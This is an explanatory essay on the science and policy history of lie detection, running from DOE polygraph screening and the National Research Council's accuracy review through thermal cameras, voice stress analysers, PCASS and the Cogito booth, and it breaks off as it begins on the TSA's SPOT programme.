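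The FBI tested Lee again in February 1999 and judged his answers deceptive on two questions and inconclusive on two others. He appears to have made admissions afterwards, which led to a confrontational interview and then to searches of his office and computer files. Investigators found that he had moved files from secure to insecure computers. Prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling classified information but never with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one count. The third test therefore helped to uncover a security violation. No court decided whether Lee had spied for China, so the case provides no basis for judging which examiners read him correctly.

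### Screening at the weapons laboratories

In February 1998 President Clinton ordered the Department of Energy to overhaul its counterintelligence work and consider polygraph screening. In March 1999 the department began a polygraph programme for about 800 people in high-risk posts. It was the first since the department's creation in 1977, but the nuclear site at Oak Ridge had used polygraph screening before then.

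In *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, Alfred Cumming (2003) of the Congressional Research Service reports that the department proposed testing about 3,000 people in August 1999 and that Congress raised the number to 13,000 that October. After laboratory staff protested, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson announced in December that 800 would be enough. Congress responded in 2000 by extending the requirement to about 20,000. By 2003 the department had removed overlapping categories and put the figure at about 16,000.

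The department usually used the Test for Espionage and Sabotage, a version of the comparison question test. The National Research Council describes the department's method in detail. The full examination covered six subjects: espionage, sabotage, terrorism, disclosure of classified information, unauthorised contact with foreigners, and deliberate damage to a government or defence system. Typical questions were "Have you been involved in espionage against the United States?" and "Have you had any unauthorized foreign contact?"

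Each run of questions took four to seven minutes, and an uncomplicated session lasted about two and a half hours. A supervisor watched remotely, and a video recording showed the employee's face beside the charts. The examiner, a colleague, a supervisor and a quality control reviewer evaluated the data. They could report "no significant response", "significant response" or "no opinion". A significant response led to more testing, interviews or investigation. Employees could refuse the test, but the department could then deny them the post. Employees in the most sensitive programmes had to repeat the test at least every five years.

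The department argued that screening would deter leaks, reveal them early, speed up temporary clearances and let employees under suspicion resolve doubts quickly. Many scientists were not convinced. An association of current and retired staff at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California called polygraphs unreliable and incapable of catching spies. A panel advising the House intelligence committee agreed in 2000 that the polygraph was less precise than scientists expect, but still considered it essential to counterintelligence. In 2001 Congress told the department to design a new programme that took account of a review then under way at the National Academy of Sciences.

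### What the review found in the research

A committee of experts carried out the review for the National Research Council, the academy's research body. The department had asked the committee to examine research on the validity and reliability of polygraph tests, "in particular for personnel security screening". It concentrated on validity, because consistent results are of little use if they are wrong.

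Nearly all the evidence concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes. The committee used 57 studies to quantify accuracy, 50 from laboratories and seven from the files of police forces and examiners. The National Research Council wrote that most of the relevant studies fell below the quality that the main American science funders normally require.

The laboratory studies yielded 52 sets of results from 3,099 examinations. Their median accuracy index was 0.86, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, and the middle half of the results fell between 0.81 and 0.91. The seven field studies covered 582 tests and had a median of 0.89, which is not meaningfully different from the laboratory figure.

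Results varied widely around the medians. In studies where about 10 per cent of truthful people failed, the share of liars caught ranged from 43 to 100 per cent. Small samples explain only part of this variation, and the National Research Council had little success in finding other causes. Accuracy did not differ consistently with a study's size, design quality or funder. Newer studies found no higher accuracy than older ones, and if anything slightly lower. Concealed information tests had a higher median than comparison question tests, 0.88 against 0.85, but that gap could be due to chance.

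Four of the 57 studies simulated screening by having some volunteers commit a staged offence and then asking everyone general questions. Barland, Honts and Barger (1989) ran three such experiments. In the first, examiners missed 66 per cent of the guilty. They caught more in the second, but had little success identifying which offence each guilty person had committed. The third retested some of the same people, which made its results harder to interpret. Two pilot studies of tests for job applicants, by Raskin and Kircher (1990) and Honts and Amato (1999), ranked in the bottom quarter for accuracy.

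The remaining simulation, by Reed, a researcher at the Pentagon's polygraph school, assessed the Test for Espionage and Sabotage itself. The test had an accuracy index of 0.90 and correctly classified about 85 per cent of liars and about 78 per cent of truthful people. However, the procedure favoured the test. Volunteers playing spies had orders to confess as soon as the examiner confronted them. When a truthful volunteer failed, the examiner asked more questions, and if these turned up an innocent explanation for the reaction, the researchers could drop that person from the study. If 30 of 100 truthful volunteers failed and the researchers dropped ten of them, 20 failures would remain among 90 people. The false positive rate would fall from 30 per cent to 22 per cent without any improvement in the test.

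Only one study, Brownlie, Johnson and Knill (1998), reported results from real screening. It examined 769 tests of applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport. The accuracy index was 0.81, well above chance but again in the bottom quarter, and the study did not meet the committee's minimum standards. The examiners asked about convictions, bankruptcies and recent marijuana use. At least some of those answers can be checked against records, which is rarely possible with answers about spying.

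Several of the screening studies also found that examiners who could tell that someone was lying could not reliably tell which answer was the lie. Examiners use a strong reaction to decide what to ask next, so a spy who reacts to the wrong question might admit some minor lapse, satisfy the examiner and leave with the serious offence undiscovered.

The committee found little evidence on whether the polygraph works equally well for everyone. In one set of 1,141 training examinations, truthful African American examinees failed significantly more often than truthful white examinees. A second set, of 375 examinations, showed no reliable difference. Nobody had published a report on the larger set, so the question remained unresolved.

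The committee concluded that specific-incident polygraph tests detect lies "well above chance, though well below perfection" when the people tested resemble those in the studies and have not been trained to beat the test. It would not extend this finding to screening, where it judged accuracy "almost certainly lower" because the questions are vaguer and the truth is harder to establish. It also warned that a determined spy might learn to defeat the test.

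The National Research Council called the theoretical rationale for the polygraph "quite weak" and found that polygraph research had not accumulated knowledge as a normal scientific field does. It expected further work on technique to bring only modest gains, because many things other than lying can produce the same bodily reactions. Computer scoring might help in theory, but nobody had shown that it was more accurate than scoring by hand. None of the alternatives to the polygraph had outperformed it.

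### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

To show what these findings meant for the weapons laboratories, the committee imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, taking a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which it considered higher than a real polygraph was likely to achieve. It calculated the results at two thresholds. The last row below applies the formula for positive predictive value.

| | Sensitive threshold | Lenient threshold |
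|---|---:|---:|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of those failing who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

At the sensitive threshold, 1,606 people fail, and only one in 200 of them is a spy. The department would have to investigate them all or damage the careers of hundreds of innocent people. At the lenient threshold, only 41 people fail, and about one in 20 of them is a spy. But eight of the ten spies pass and keep their access to secrets.

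A pass is not very informative either. Each employee's chance of being a spy is 1 in 1,000 before the test and still 8 in 9,959, or about 1 in 1,245, after passing at the lenient threshold. An agency that relaxes its other precautions because its staff have passed is relying on almost no evidence. The committee called this kind of overconfidence a danger to national security.

Failing the same test is much stronger evidence of guilt in a criminal investigation. If 5,000 of the 10,000 people were guilty, between 83 and 98 per cent of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the threshold. The National Research Council found that the base rate affects this percentage much more than the threshold or the accuracy of the test. Nobody knows the number of spies, but the committee noted that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. Lesser offences, such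 as telling a spouse something classified, are probably much more common, so a failed test is better evidence of them.

The department seemed to use a lenient threshold. Few of its tests showed significant reactions, and it seldom concluded that an employee had lied about a major security breach. Under the simple statistical model behind the committee's table, a test that flags 4 per cent of truthful people catches about half of liars if its accuracy index is 0.90, and fewer than a third if it is 0.80. The committee therefore warned that programmes that failed so few people would miss most spies who did not confess.

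Doctors also screen healthy people with imperfect tests, but they can usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test, and no such test exists for spying. The committee concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate to justify relying on it for employee screening in federal agencies. It accepted that polygraph testing might deter misconduct and prompt admissions, but it advised agencies that kept the test to treat a failure only as a reason to investigate, never as grounds for action against an employee.

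### Do mock crimes understate accuracy?

Polygraph examiners argue that laboratory studies make their test look worse than it is because the volunteers have little to lose. On their theory, people react most strongly to the question that worries them most. A real spy facing prison should therefore react more strongly to a question about espionage than a student who pretended to steal a key would to a question about the theft. A truthful employee with a career at stake should also worry more about the comparison questions. Higher stakes would then widen the gap between liars and truthful people.

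Two earlier meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, suggested that polygraph tests are more accurate when examinees are more motivated, though both had serious limitations. The American Polygraph Association (1997) maintained that the evidence supported the "high validity" of polygraph examinations. It later cited 80 research projects with accuracy between 80 and 98 per cent. The association conceded that most of the projects concerned specific incidents, but saw no reason to expect accuracy to drop substantially in screening, since the instrument takes the same measurements and the same psychological principles may apply. It also said that mock crimes could hardly reproduce real conditions.

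The committee thought that laboratory studies were more likely to overstate accuracy than to understate it. Higher stakes frighten truthful people as well as deceptive ones, and theory alone could not establish which effect was stronger. The experiments could not establish this either, because only one in the committee's collection, by Ginton and colleagues (1982), involved stakes that mattered to people's lives outside the laboratory, and it was too small to be useful.

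The committee therefore looked at medicine, where researchers have often compared a test's early results with its later performance. New diagnostic tests usually do worse in everyday use, because developers try them on clear-cut cases with expert staff and well-kept equipment, whereas ordinary patients have milder disease, have other illnesses and take medication. Laboratory polygraph studies have similar advantages, since the volunteers know exactly what they did and whether they are lying about it, they take the test soon afterwards, and the examiners are better trained than most.

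Field studies have real stakes, but their slightly higher median does not vindicate the examiners, because two things push the apparent accuracy up. Examiners in real cases usually know something about the evidence, which can influence both the questioning and the scoring, and some errors go unnoticed, as Vrij describes.

The committee could not say how large the overestimate was, so its conclusion rests on judgement. It is still the more convincing position. Laboratories and security offices differ in many ways besides the stakes, and most of those differences make a real test harder. The association's point about realism also weakens its own case, because mock crimes that cannot reproduce real conditions cannot show that the polygraph works in them. Even if the examiners were right, that would not justify screening thousands of employees to find a handful of spies, because the committee's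 table already assumed an index of 0.90, above the median for either kind of study.

### The department's response

Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham acknowledged the findings in April 2003 but proposed to keep the programme. He said the department used the polygraph alongside other information, and only to trigger further investigation. This matched the committee's recommendation on how to treat people who failed, but did not address the problem of spies who passed. Senator Jeff Bingaman of New Mexico warned that false confidence in the test "can be the real danger to national security". Pete Domenici, the state's other senator, called the system an affront and asked the department to reconsider.

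That September the deputy secretary, Kyle McSlarrow, told the Senate that he had recommended cutting the number of people subject to mandatory screening from potentially more than 20,000 to about 4,500. He also wanted random tests for some other staff, citing the committee's remark that these probably deter people better than tests at fixed intervals. The department published a similar proposal in January 2005.

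The final rule, which took effect in October 2006, ended screening without a specific cause. Cumming (2007), in an updated *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, listed five causes:

- a counterintelligence evaluation suggesting, for example, secret dealings with a foreign power
- an assignment for which another agency requires a test
- a request from an agency that is about to receive the employee
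- an investigation of a specific incident
- selection for a random counterintelligence evaluation

Random testing is hard to distinguish from screening, since a person selected at random has done nothing to attract suspicion. The change was still large. The department expected to test between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2006 and 2007. It also required audio and video recordings of every examination and said it would not deny anyone access to secrets solely because of a polygraph result.

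The committee had also called for a broad research programme, run largely by an organisation with no stake in any particular technique. Congress provided $500,000 for the National Science Foundation and the White House science office to study new methods jointly. In their 2006 report, they found few theoretical models linking deception to human reactions and no standard way to compare techniques. They asked for data on real security breaches, which would have supplied some of the missing ground truth. Congress had also asked which agencies should support the research and how to coordinate it, but Cumming found no such recommendations in the report.

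### Reviews since 2003

Polygraph examiners have since published larger reviews of their own. The American Polygraph Association's *Meta-Analytic Survey of Criterion Accuracy of Validated Polygraph Techniques* (2011) put accuracy at 89 per cent for tests about a single event and 85 per cent for tests covering several issues. Those figures leave out inconclusive results, which made up about one in eight of the tests on several issues. Counting them lowers the share of correct results in those tests to about 74 per cent.

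The psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar, longtime critics of the comparison question test, updated the council's review in 2019 in *Current Status of Forensic Lie Detection With the Comparison Question Technique*. They concluded that the quality of the research had changed little since 2003 and that the council's main findings still stood.

Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021) were more favourable in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test*, which pooled 138 sets of results. They found that accuracy rose with the examinees' motivation, as practitioners had long argued. However, they recommended the test for settings with a moderate base rate, which would include many criminal investigations but not a search for a few spies among thousands of employees.

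## Heat cameras, voice analysers and handheld polygraphs after 2001

A straightforward polygraph session at the US weapons laboratories took about two and a half hours and required a trained examiner. That was practical for employees with access to secrets, but not for everyone in an airport queue. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government wanted to find people planning violence before they boarded a plane, and existing checks were poorly suited to this. Pavlidis and Levine (2002), in *Thermal Facial Screening for Deception Detection*, were concerned about a traveller with no criminal or terrorist record who bought a ticket on credit like everyone else. They argued that only a test for deceit would catch such a person. The test would have to be fast, work without straps or wires, and need no highly skilled operator.

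The aviation security act that Congress passed after the 2001 attacks provided for technologies such as voice stress analysis to keep dangerous people off aircraft, according to *Assessing the Validity of Voice Stress Analysis Tools in a Jail Setting* (Damphousse, Pointon and colleagues, 2007). The Pentagon wanted standoff sensing, or taking bodily readings without attaching anything to the person. In *Surreptitious Lie Detector*, Schneier quotes a call for proposals, due in January 2006, for a device that would bounce microwave or laser beams off people's skin without their knowledge. In January 2007, a Pentagon directive extended the polygraph programme to other methods under the new name "credibility assessment" (FAS, *DoD Adds "Credibility Assessment" to Polygraph Program*).

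Companies hurried to supply the new market. Elkins, Burgoon and Nunamaker (2012), in *Vocal Analysis Software for Security Screening*, report that US customs officials thought many of these companies were "selling solutions in search of a problem".

### Thermal imaging

Ioannis Pavlidis worked at the engineering company Honeywell and James Levine at the Mayo Clinic. Their camera was originally meant to see through disguises, because wigs and heavy make-up distort a face's heat pattern, according to HealthDay's *The Flushed Face of Falsehood* (2002).

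Pavlidis and Levine got the idea of using heat cameras on liars from an experiment on fright. The researchers let six volunteers relax in a quiet, dim room and then made a sudden loud noise. The skin around the volunteers' eyes warmed within 300 milliseconds, and the warmth faded within 10 to 30 seconds. The forehead, nose and chin did not seem to change. Pavlidis and Levine took this as a facial version of the fight-or-flight response, in which extra blood reaches the eye muscles so that a threatened person can look around quickly. They expected the fear of being caught in a lie to have the same effect, which software would measure by estimating blood flow from skin temperature. But a truthful traveller who is afraid of missing a flight, or of the officer, might show the same warming.

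In January 2002 Pavlidis, Levine and their colleague Norman Eberhardt published a test of the camera in Nature, using 20 volunteers in a mock crime. The camera correctly classified six of the eight guilty volunteers and 11 of the 12 innocent ones. A polygraph examination also classified six of the guilty correctly but only eight of the innocent, so the camera's whole advantage came from three innocent people. The Independent reported the inventors' view that the camera was as good as the polygraph and could be used at airports.

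The National Research Council found in its 2003 review that the experiment had been larger than the Nature paper suggested. The Pentagon's polygraph school had run it with 30 trainees at an army base and dropped five for uncooperative or other problem behaviour, leaving 12 liars and 13 truthful people. The paper covered only 20 of these 25, without explaining how they were chosen, and four of the five missing people were liars. If the camera had missed all four, it would have caught only half of the liars.

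In the school's own analysis, the camera had an accuracy index of 0.70, against 0.88 for the polygraph. Combining the two raised the index to 0.92, but nobody had checked the result on new people, so some or all of the gain may have been due to chance. The Nature paper did not specify what reading counted as a lie. The National Research Council called the study "a flawed and incomplete evaluation" and rejected it as evidence for using the camera to detect lies.

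In *Thermal Imaging as a Lie Detection Tool at Airports*, Warmelink, Vrij and colleagues (2011) tested the method where its inventors wanted to use it. In the departure hall of an international airport, 51 passengers either told the truth or lied about their trip while a camera recorded their skin temperature. On average, the liars' skin grew warmer during the interview and the truth tellers' did not. The interviewers also judged who was lying, without seeing the recordings.

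| | Truth tellers correctly classified | Liars correctly classified |
|---|---:|---:|
| Thermal camera | 64% | 69% |
| Interviewers | 72% | 77% |

Adding the camera's readings to the interviewers' judgements did not improve accuracy. This is more damaging than the camera's lower score, because its inventors had proposed it as an aid to the officer asking the questions. At this level of accuracy, the camera would also wrongly flag 36 of every 100 honest passengers.

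People differ in how their faces warm, which may explain part of the problem. *Thermal Facial Analysis for Deception Detection* reports that software could tell a person's lies from their true answers 87 per cent of the time when it was trained on other answers by the same person, but models meant to work across different people did not generalise well. A border officer meeting a traveller for the first time has no recordings of that traveller's known lies with which to train the software.

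The US Army pursued a different use of thermal cameras with its RED-FLAG prototype, which monitored the pores of the skin, which open as a person sweats. In a 2009 presentation obtained by The Intercept, the developers announced "a scientific breakthrough" and said they had definitively established a correlation between the number of open pores and the activity of the nervous system. Interrogators could hide the camera and use it without the person's consent or knowledge. But the correlation would show only that the camera could detect from a distance the sweating that a polygraph's electrodes already record.

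RED-FLAG never left development. In 2012 another Pentagon office gave a company nearly $100,000 to design a handheld version that would also track breathing and tiny facial movements, but funding stopped after the first phase.

### Voice stress analysis

Voice analysers were already on the market in 2001. They need only a microphone and a computer, and they can work over the telephone or on recordings. The theory behind them comes from a 1971 article by Lippold on tiny tremors in contracting muscles. Developers reasoned that the stress of lying alters these tremors in the vocal cords and that a machine could detect the change.

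The best-known product, the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer (CVSA), draws a waveform for each answer. An answer counts as truthful if the waveform peaks like an upside-down V, and as deceptive if the peak is flattened. Its maker listed more than 1,400 American law enforcement agencies as users. An Israeli rival, Layered Voice Analysis (LVA), is supposed to apply 8,000 algorithms to 129 voice frequencies and to recognise lies, anxiety, uncertainty and sexual arousal. Its developers had not released the method for scientific review.

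Laboratory studies had suggested that voice analysis programs could detect stress, but not that they could tell a liar's stress from anyone else's. Manufacturers replied that laboratory volunteers had nothing to lose. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, therefore paid for a test in a jail.

Damphousse and colleagues interviewed 319 men whom police had arrested within the previous day in Oklahoma County. They asked each man whether he had used marijuana in the past 30 days, or cocaine, heroin, methamphetamine or PCP in the past 72 hours, and then took a urine sample. The two companies had approved the questions. The urine tests provided ground truth without a mock crime, which few studies in the field have done. The men had a reason to lie and decided for themselves whether to do so.

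After taking the companies' normal training, which lasted about a week, the researchers judged each answer from the software's output. Certified examiners from the companies judged the output separately.

| Program and judge | Lies flagged | True answers flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| CVSA, researchers | 16 of 81 (20%) | 78 of 763 (10%) |
| CVSA, company expert | 7 of 36 (19%) | 102 of 379 (27%) |
| LVA, researchers | 10 of 67 (15%) | 32 of 667 (5%) |
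| LVA, company experts | 3 of 68 (4%) | 45 of 668 (7%) |

Both programs missed at least four out of five lies, whether the researchers or the company experts judged the output. The researchers flagged lies more often than true answers, but the company experts did the reverse. If the output contained a real sign of lying, the company experts should have been better at finding it, because they knew the software best. The researchers had also met the men, so their small advantage may have come from something other than the software. The CVSA expert declined to judge about half of the answers because of sound problems.

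Damphousse, in *Voice Stress Analysis*, weighed the lies caught against the false alarms and put the programs' accuracy at about 50 per cent, the same as flipping a coin. The researchers using CVSA classified 83 per cent of all answers correctly, which looks better, but most answers were true, and calling every answer true would have scored 90 per cent.

The software may still have made people more honest. Only 14 per cent of the drug users in this study lied about their drug use, compared with 40 per cent in an earlier pen-and-paper survey at the same jail. The two groups were different men, interviewed about three years apart, and the earlier survey was longer, so the software may not explain the whole difference. But the lower rate fits the older experiment in which students confessed when researchers wired them to a fake lie detector. The effect might fade as people learn how accurate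 the software really is.

The University of Arizona group behind the AVATAR interviewing kiosk, which analyses the voice among other signals, also tested LVA. Elkins and colleagues recorded volunteers as they lied, took part in a mock crime or went through stressful tasks. The program's verdicts were again no better than chance. Some of the measurements behind the verdicts, those labelled stress, fear and cognitive effort, did differ between truthful and deceptive speech. But the group's own models, built from the program's measurements, classified only 46 to 62 per cent of the speech correctly.

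The vendors replied that their algorithms work only when the stakes are real. That is a reasonable objection to the Arizona experiments, but the jail study had already tested LVA on men in custody. Elkins and colleagues concluded that a screening system should combine voice analysis with other sensors, since some people control their voices well. A weak measurement can be useful alongside others, though in the airport study the thermal camera added nothing to the interviewers' judgement.

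Horvath and colleagues tested LVA again in 2013, this time in police questioning, and Discover's *More bad news for voice lie detection* reported another poor result. According to Criminal Legal News' *Guilty Voice*, public agencies in California have still spent at least hundreds of thousands of dollars on CVSA since 2020, and the state's prison system kept using it to assess prisoners' complaints about staff.

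### The handheld polygraph

American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan had to decide which local people to let onto their bases as guards, interpreters and labourers, but they could rarely check anyone's background. In a 2007 memo from Camp Cropper, a US detention camp near Baghdad, the head of an intelligence team asked for a machine to help interrogators. He wrote that the army was recruiting younger and less experienced interrogators, who often had to rely on instinct.

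The Pentagon's handheld polygraph was the Preliminary Credibility Assessment Screening System, or PCASS. Dedman (2008), in *New U.S. weapon*, describes it as a computer with three wires leading to sensors on the hand. Two electrodes measure sweating, and a clip on a fingertip measures the pulse. The device does not record breathing or blood pressure, so both supporters and critics expected it to be less accurate than a full polygraph.

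An interpreter asked around 20 questions, such as "Are the lights on in this room?" and "Are you a member of the Taliban?", and the PCASS operator entered each answer. About a minute after the last answer, the screen showed green for truthful, red for deceptive or yellow for undecided. A Pentagon polygraph examiner needed a degree, a 13-week course and a six-month internship, but a PCASS operator needed only a week of training because the computer made the decision. The army bought 94 of the devices at $7,500 each and began issuing them in Afghanistan in April 2008. Pentagon rules barred their use on American personnel.

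Officials told their superiors that PCASS was 82 to 90 per cent accurate. Dedman obtained the three studies behind the claim and found that the researchers had left out everyone who got a yellow result. Counting those people lowered the figure to between 63 and 79 per cent.

*Preliminary Credibility Assessment Screening System*, a summary on a British polygraph website, reports that across five laboratory studies about 23 per cent of results were inconclusive and 80 per cent of the rest were correct. At those rates, if the device tested 100 people, it would give 23 of them a yellow, or inconclusive, result, classify roughly 62 correctly and get about 15 wrong. Because the 80 per cent figure excludes inconclusive results, the device correctly classifies only about 62 per cent of everyone it tests.

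Both figures are legitimate if the Pentagon says which one it is using. A yellow light is not the same kind of error as a green light for an insurgent, because the operator knows to keep asking questions. But a commander who hears "80 per cent accurate" will not guess that the device gives no answer for almost a quarter of the people tested. Leaving out the yellows also makes a device look better the more often it gives no result, because the hard cases are excluded.

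The experiments had other weaknesses. Before the Pentagon approved PCASS, its researchers had tested it on only 226 people, all of them Americans answering in English. They were army recruits in South Carolina and civilians in Ohio who had replied to classified advertisements. The military also tried the device in Iraq and Qatar, but only to see whether it was sturdy and easy to use.

Donald Krapohl, who led the project, said that even if PCASS were only 60 per cent accurate, the alternative was to go back to worse methods. He described it as a triage device that would help officers decide whom to examine further. If 100 people applied for ten jobs and 50 got green lights, a commander could choose from those 50.

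This argument has some merit. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 20 of them are insurgents, and the device sorts 80 per cent of each group correctly with no yellow results. It gives red lights to 16 insurgents and 196 other people. Four of the 788 people with green lights are insurgents, or about one in 200, compared with one in 50 among all applicants. If the commander has plenty of applicants, rejecting 196 harmless people does not make the base less safe, though it is unfair to them.

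But this works only if the device is as accurate on frightened Afghans speaking through an interpreter as on volunteers in Ohio, and nobody had tested that. Stephen Fienberg, the statistician who chaired the National Research Council's polygraph committee, told Dedman that he could not understand how anyone thought PCASS was ready. He worried most about insurgents who got a green light, because interrogators would focus on the people who got red ones. The designers had tried to reduce this danger by setting the software to show red on slight evidence.

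Krapohl also did not show that PCASS was better than the soldiers' own judgement. He may have been right that it was, since an American government review of the research, quoted in The Intercept, found that people who watch for signs of lying do little or no better than chance. But the interviewers in the airport study did much better than chance, and better than the camera.

PCASS stayed in use for years. Afghan intelligence units gave more than 30,000 PCASS tests between December 2012 and June 2016, according to Reis (2020) in *Counterintelligence in Afghanistan*. Over 400 Afghans lost positions close to coalition troops as a result. At the time, Afghan soldiers and police were attacking the coalition troops they worked with, and had killed more than 140 of them since 2007. Reis, who observed the programme in Kabul, considered PCASS effective at both finding and deterring threats.

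If the device helped to prevent attacks, it was well worth its price. But the figures do not show how accurate it was, because nobody knows how many of the 400 were dangerous or how many insurgents passed. The removals amount to just over 1 per cent of the tests. If PCASS made mistakes as often as it did in the laboratory, it should have flagged far more people, so officials probably relied heavily on other evidence. They used PCASS alongside equipment that extracted messages, contacts and locations from people's phones.

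### The Cogito booth

In the summer of 2006, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport checkpoints, tested an automated interrogation booth at the airport in Knoxville, Tennessee. *Which Travelers Have 'Hostile Intent'?* (Karp and Meckler, 2006) describes how it worked. The passenger sat behind a curtain, put on headphones and placed one hand on a sensor that recorded blood pressure, pulse and sweating. The passenger used the other hand to answer questions on a touch screen.

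An Israeli company, Suspect Detection Systems, made the booth, which was called Cogito. It was designed to question passengers in their own language for no more than five minutes, using 15 to 20 questions chosen partly by nationality, age and sex. The software compared a passenger's reactions to each question with their reactions to other questions, as a polygraph examiner does, and with the reactions of similar people. It then cleared the passenger or called for an officer. Each machine cost about $200,000.

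Shabtai Shoval, the company's chief executive, said that Cogito was designed to detect something all terrorists have, "the fear of being caught". He also said that terrorists often learn to stay cool and hide their stress, so the machine was not designed to detect general nervousness. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the software can distinguish one kind of fear from another, and the company did not publish evidence that it could. The trials were also a poor test of the theory, because the "terrorists" in Knoxville were American officials on pretend missions who risked nothing if caught.

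Neither the TSA nor the company would discuss the results. The only error rates came from the company's marketing material. According to that material, the system caught 85 per cent of the people playing terrorists in its latest trial in Israel and flagged 8 per cent of innocent travellers. The company hoped to improve these figures to 90 and 4 per cent.

At an airport, the low base rate would make even those results much less useful. Take a million passengers, ten of whom are terrorists, which is surely far too many:

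| | Reported accuracy | Company's target |
|---|---:|---:|
| Terrorists flagged | 8 or 9 | 9 |
| Innocent passengers flagged | about 80,000 | about 40,000 |
| Share of those flagged who are terrorists | about 1 in 9,400 | about 1 in 4,400 |

Officers would have to interview tens of thousands of harmless people, and after the first few thousand they would have good reason to expect the next person to be harmless too. A short second interview might make this manageable, but the result would depend on how well the officers could spot a terrorist.

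Suspect Detection Systems later said that the Knoxville trial had been a success and had exposed numerous undercover agents, but did not say how many had got through. It also claimed that a five-minute session would "most assuredly" have exposed Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, who tried to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009. No independent test supports that degree of confidence. Defense Daily's *Tech Developments* also reported the company's claim that a security firm had used Cogito to screen several thousand airline employees in Latin America.

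### The JASON report

In 2008 the Pentagon asked JASON, a group of scientists that advises it on technical questions, whether any of these methods could reveal a person's intention to do harm. The Army's night-vision laboratory sponsored the study. The scientists heard from people developing or promoting such methods, including Jay Nunamaker of the Arizona group and Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for his work on facial expressions. Two years earlier Ekman had predicted to Karp and Meckler that within a year remote devices could tell whether a person's heart rate or blood pressure was well above that of the last ten people to enter an airport.

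The scientists were much less optimistic. Their main finding on remote sensors, in *Quest for Truth* (Keller-McNulty, 2008), was that no "compelling evidence yet exists" to support using them in real operations. The group considered radar, thermal cameras, eye trackers and lasers that pick up the heartbeat from vibrations. It judged most of them unproven for detecting deception and none of them mature, according to Aftergood (2021), in an article about the report's release also titled *Quest for Truth*. On the polygraph, the group agreed with the National Research Council's verdict of five years earlier.

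JASON was harshest about voice stress analysis, which it called "useless". It wrote that if the aim was to get people to tell the truth by making them believe in a lie detector, a cardboard box covered in aluminium foil would be far cheaper.

Better sensors would have solved only part of the problem. To identify a hidden attacker from a heartbeat, screeners have to measure it accurately from a distance, in a crowd and through clothing. They then have to distinguish the effect of lying from the many other things that can change a heartbeat, and establish that the lie concerns a planned attack. Engineers had made some progress on the measurement, but the other two steps depend on psychology. Keller-McNulty reported "no scientific evidence" that anyone could detect intent or other future behaviour, and noted that people who mean to do harm differ in how nervous they are and how they behave.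 A person who believes that an attack is a holy duty may not feel guilty or afraid.

Cultural differences added to the problem, since behaviour that looks abnormal to an American soldier may be ordinary in an Afghan village. The report also predicted many false positives, because hidden attackers are rare. It criticised screening programmes that counted arrests of drug smugglers and people with outstanding warrants as evidence that they could find terrorists.

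The Pentagon refused to release the report in 2010 and released it only in 2021, after a long appeal under the Freedom of Information Act. However, Scientific American's *Airport security* had already quoted the report's conclusion about intent in 2010.

JASON did not recommend abandoning remote sensors, which the Pentagon is pursuing again in 2026. It expected useful advances to come mainly from medical research and wanted extensive testing to establish whether the signals meant anything. In the meantime, it advised the Pentagon to train soldiers to understand the places where they served, to look for small improvements that would help a well-trained soldier, and to have independent scientists review its plans.

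## Screening air passengers for hostile intent: the SPOT and FAST programmes

Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), one of the screening programmes that JASON examined in 2008, was already running at American airports. TSA officers watched people in checkpoint queues for visible signs of stress, fear and deception. They used no sensors, but they assumed, as polygraph examiners do, that people with something to hide show physical signs of it. The TSA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), was also funding sensors to automate this observation through a programme called Future Attribute Screening Technology (FAST). Both programmes aimed to find people who intended harm, even if they carried nothing suspicious.

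The TSA began testing SPOT in October 2003 and started deploying it nationwide in fiscal year 2007. By 2012 the agency had about 3,000 behaviour detection officers at 176 airports and had spent about $900 million on the programme, according to *Aviation Security* (2013), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress.

### How well people spot lies

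SPOT drew partly on the work of Paul Ekman, who helped develop a system for coding facial movements in the 1970s. Ekman holds that people who hide an emotion involuntarily reveal it in "microexpressions", such as a split-second tensing of the lips. He told Scientific American that a trained observer could detect deception with 70 per cent accuracy from the face alone, and with almost 100 per cent by also watching gestures and body movements. He said he had taught about 1,000 TSA screeners.

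Charles Honts, a polygraph researcher who had trained in Ekman's coding system in the 1980s, tried to reproduce Ekman's results and failed. David Raskin, another polygraph researcher, reported similar problems. Ekman replied that they had asked yes-or-no questions, which are standard in polygraph examinations but are not allowed in his method. Honts and Raskin answered that Ekman himself had supplied the materials and the training.

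Ekman also pointed to "wizards", a few people who scored very highly at spotting liars. The psychologist Charles Bond objected that Ekman had picked them out of thousands of people, some of whom would do well by luck. Ekman said that three separate tests ruled out luck, and Bond replied that he had taken those tests into account. Outsiders had trouble judging the dispute because Ekman no longer published all the details of his work, saying that scientists in Syria, Iran and China followed the journals closely.

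GAO reviewed four meta-analyses of the wider research on detecting lies, covering more than 400 studies from the previous 60 years. On average, observers judged correctly 54 per cent of the time, slightly better than guessing, and people with police or similar training did no better than anyone else. The most studied signs, including fidgeting, shifts of posture and lack of eye contact, were only weakly linked with lying. In experiments, liars moved their hands and feet less than people telling the truth, although many people believe that liars move them more.

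Mark Frank, who has worked with Ekman, argued that these studies relied too heavily on college students, and that the stakes were often too low even when police officers took part. DHS also objected to the low stakes. GAO replied that the meta-analyses covered some high-stakes cases, including a police interview with an accused murderer. Accuracy could also be higher than the 54 per cent average under particular conditions. The interviewers in the airport study of thermal cameras did much better, but they had questioned each passenger about a specific trip, whereas SPOT officers made their first selection mainly by watching.

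### From the queue to the police

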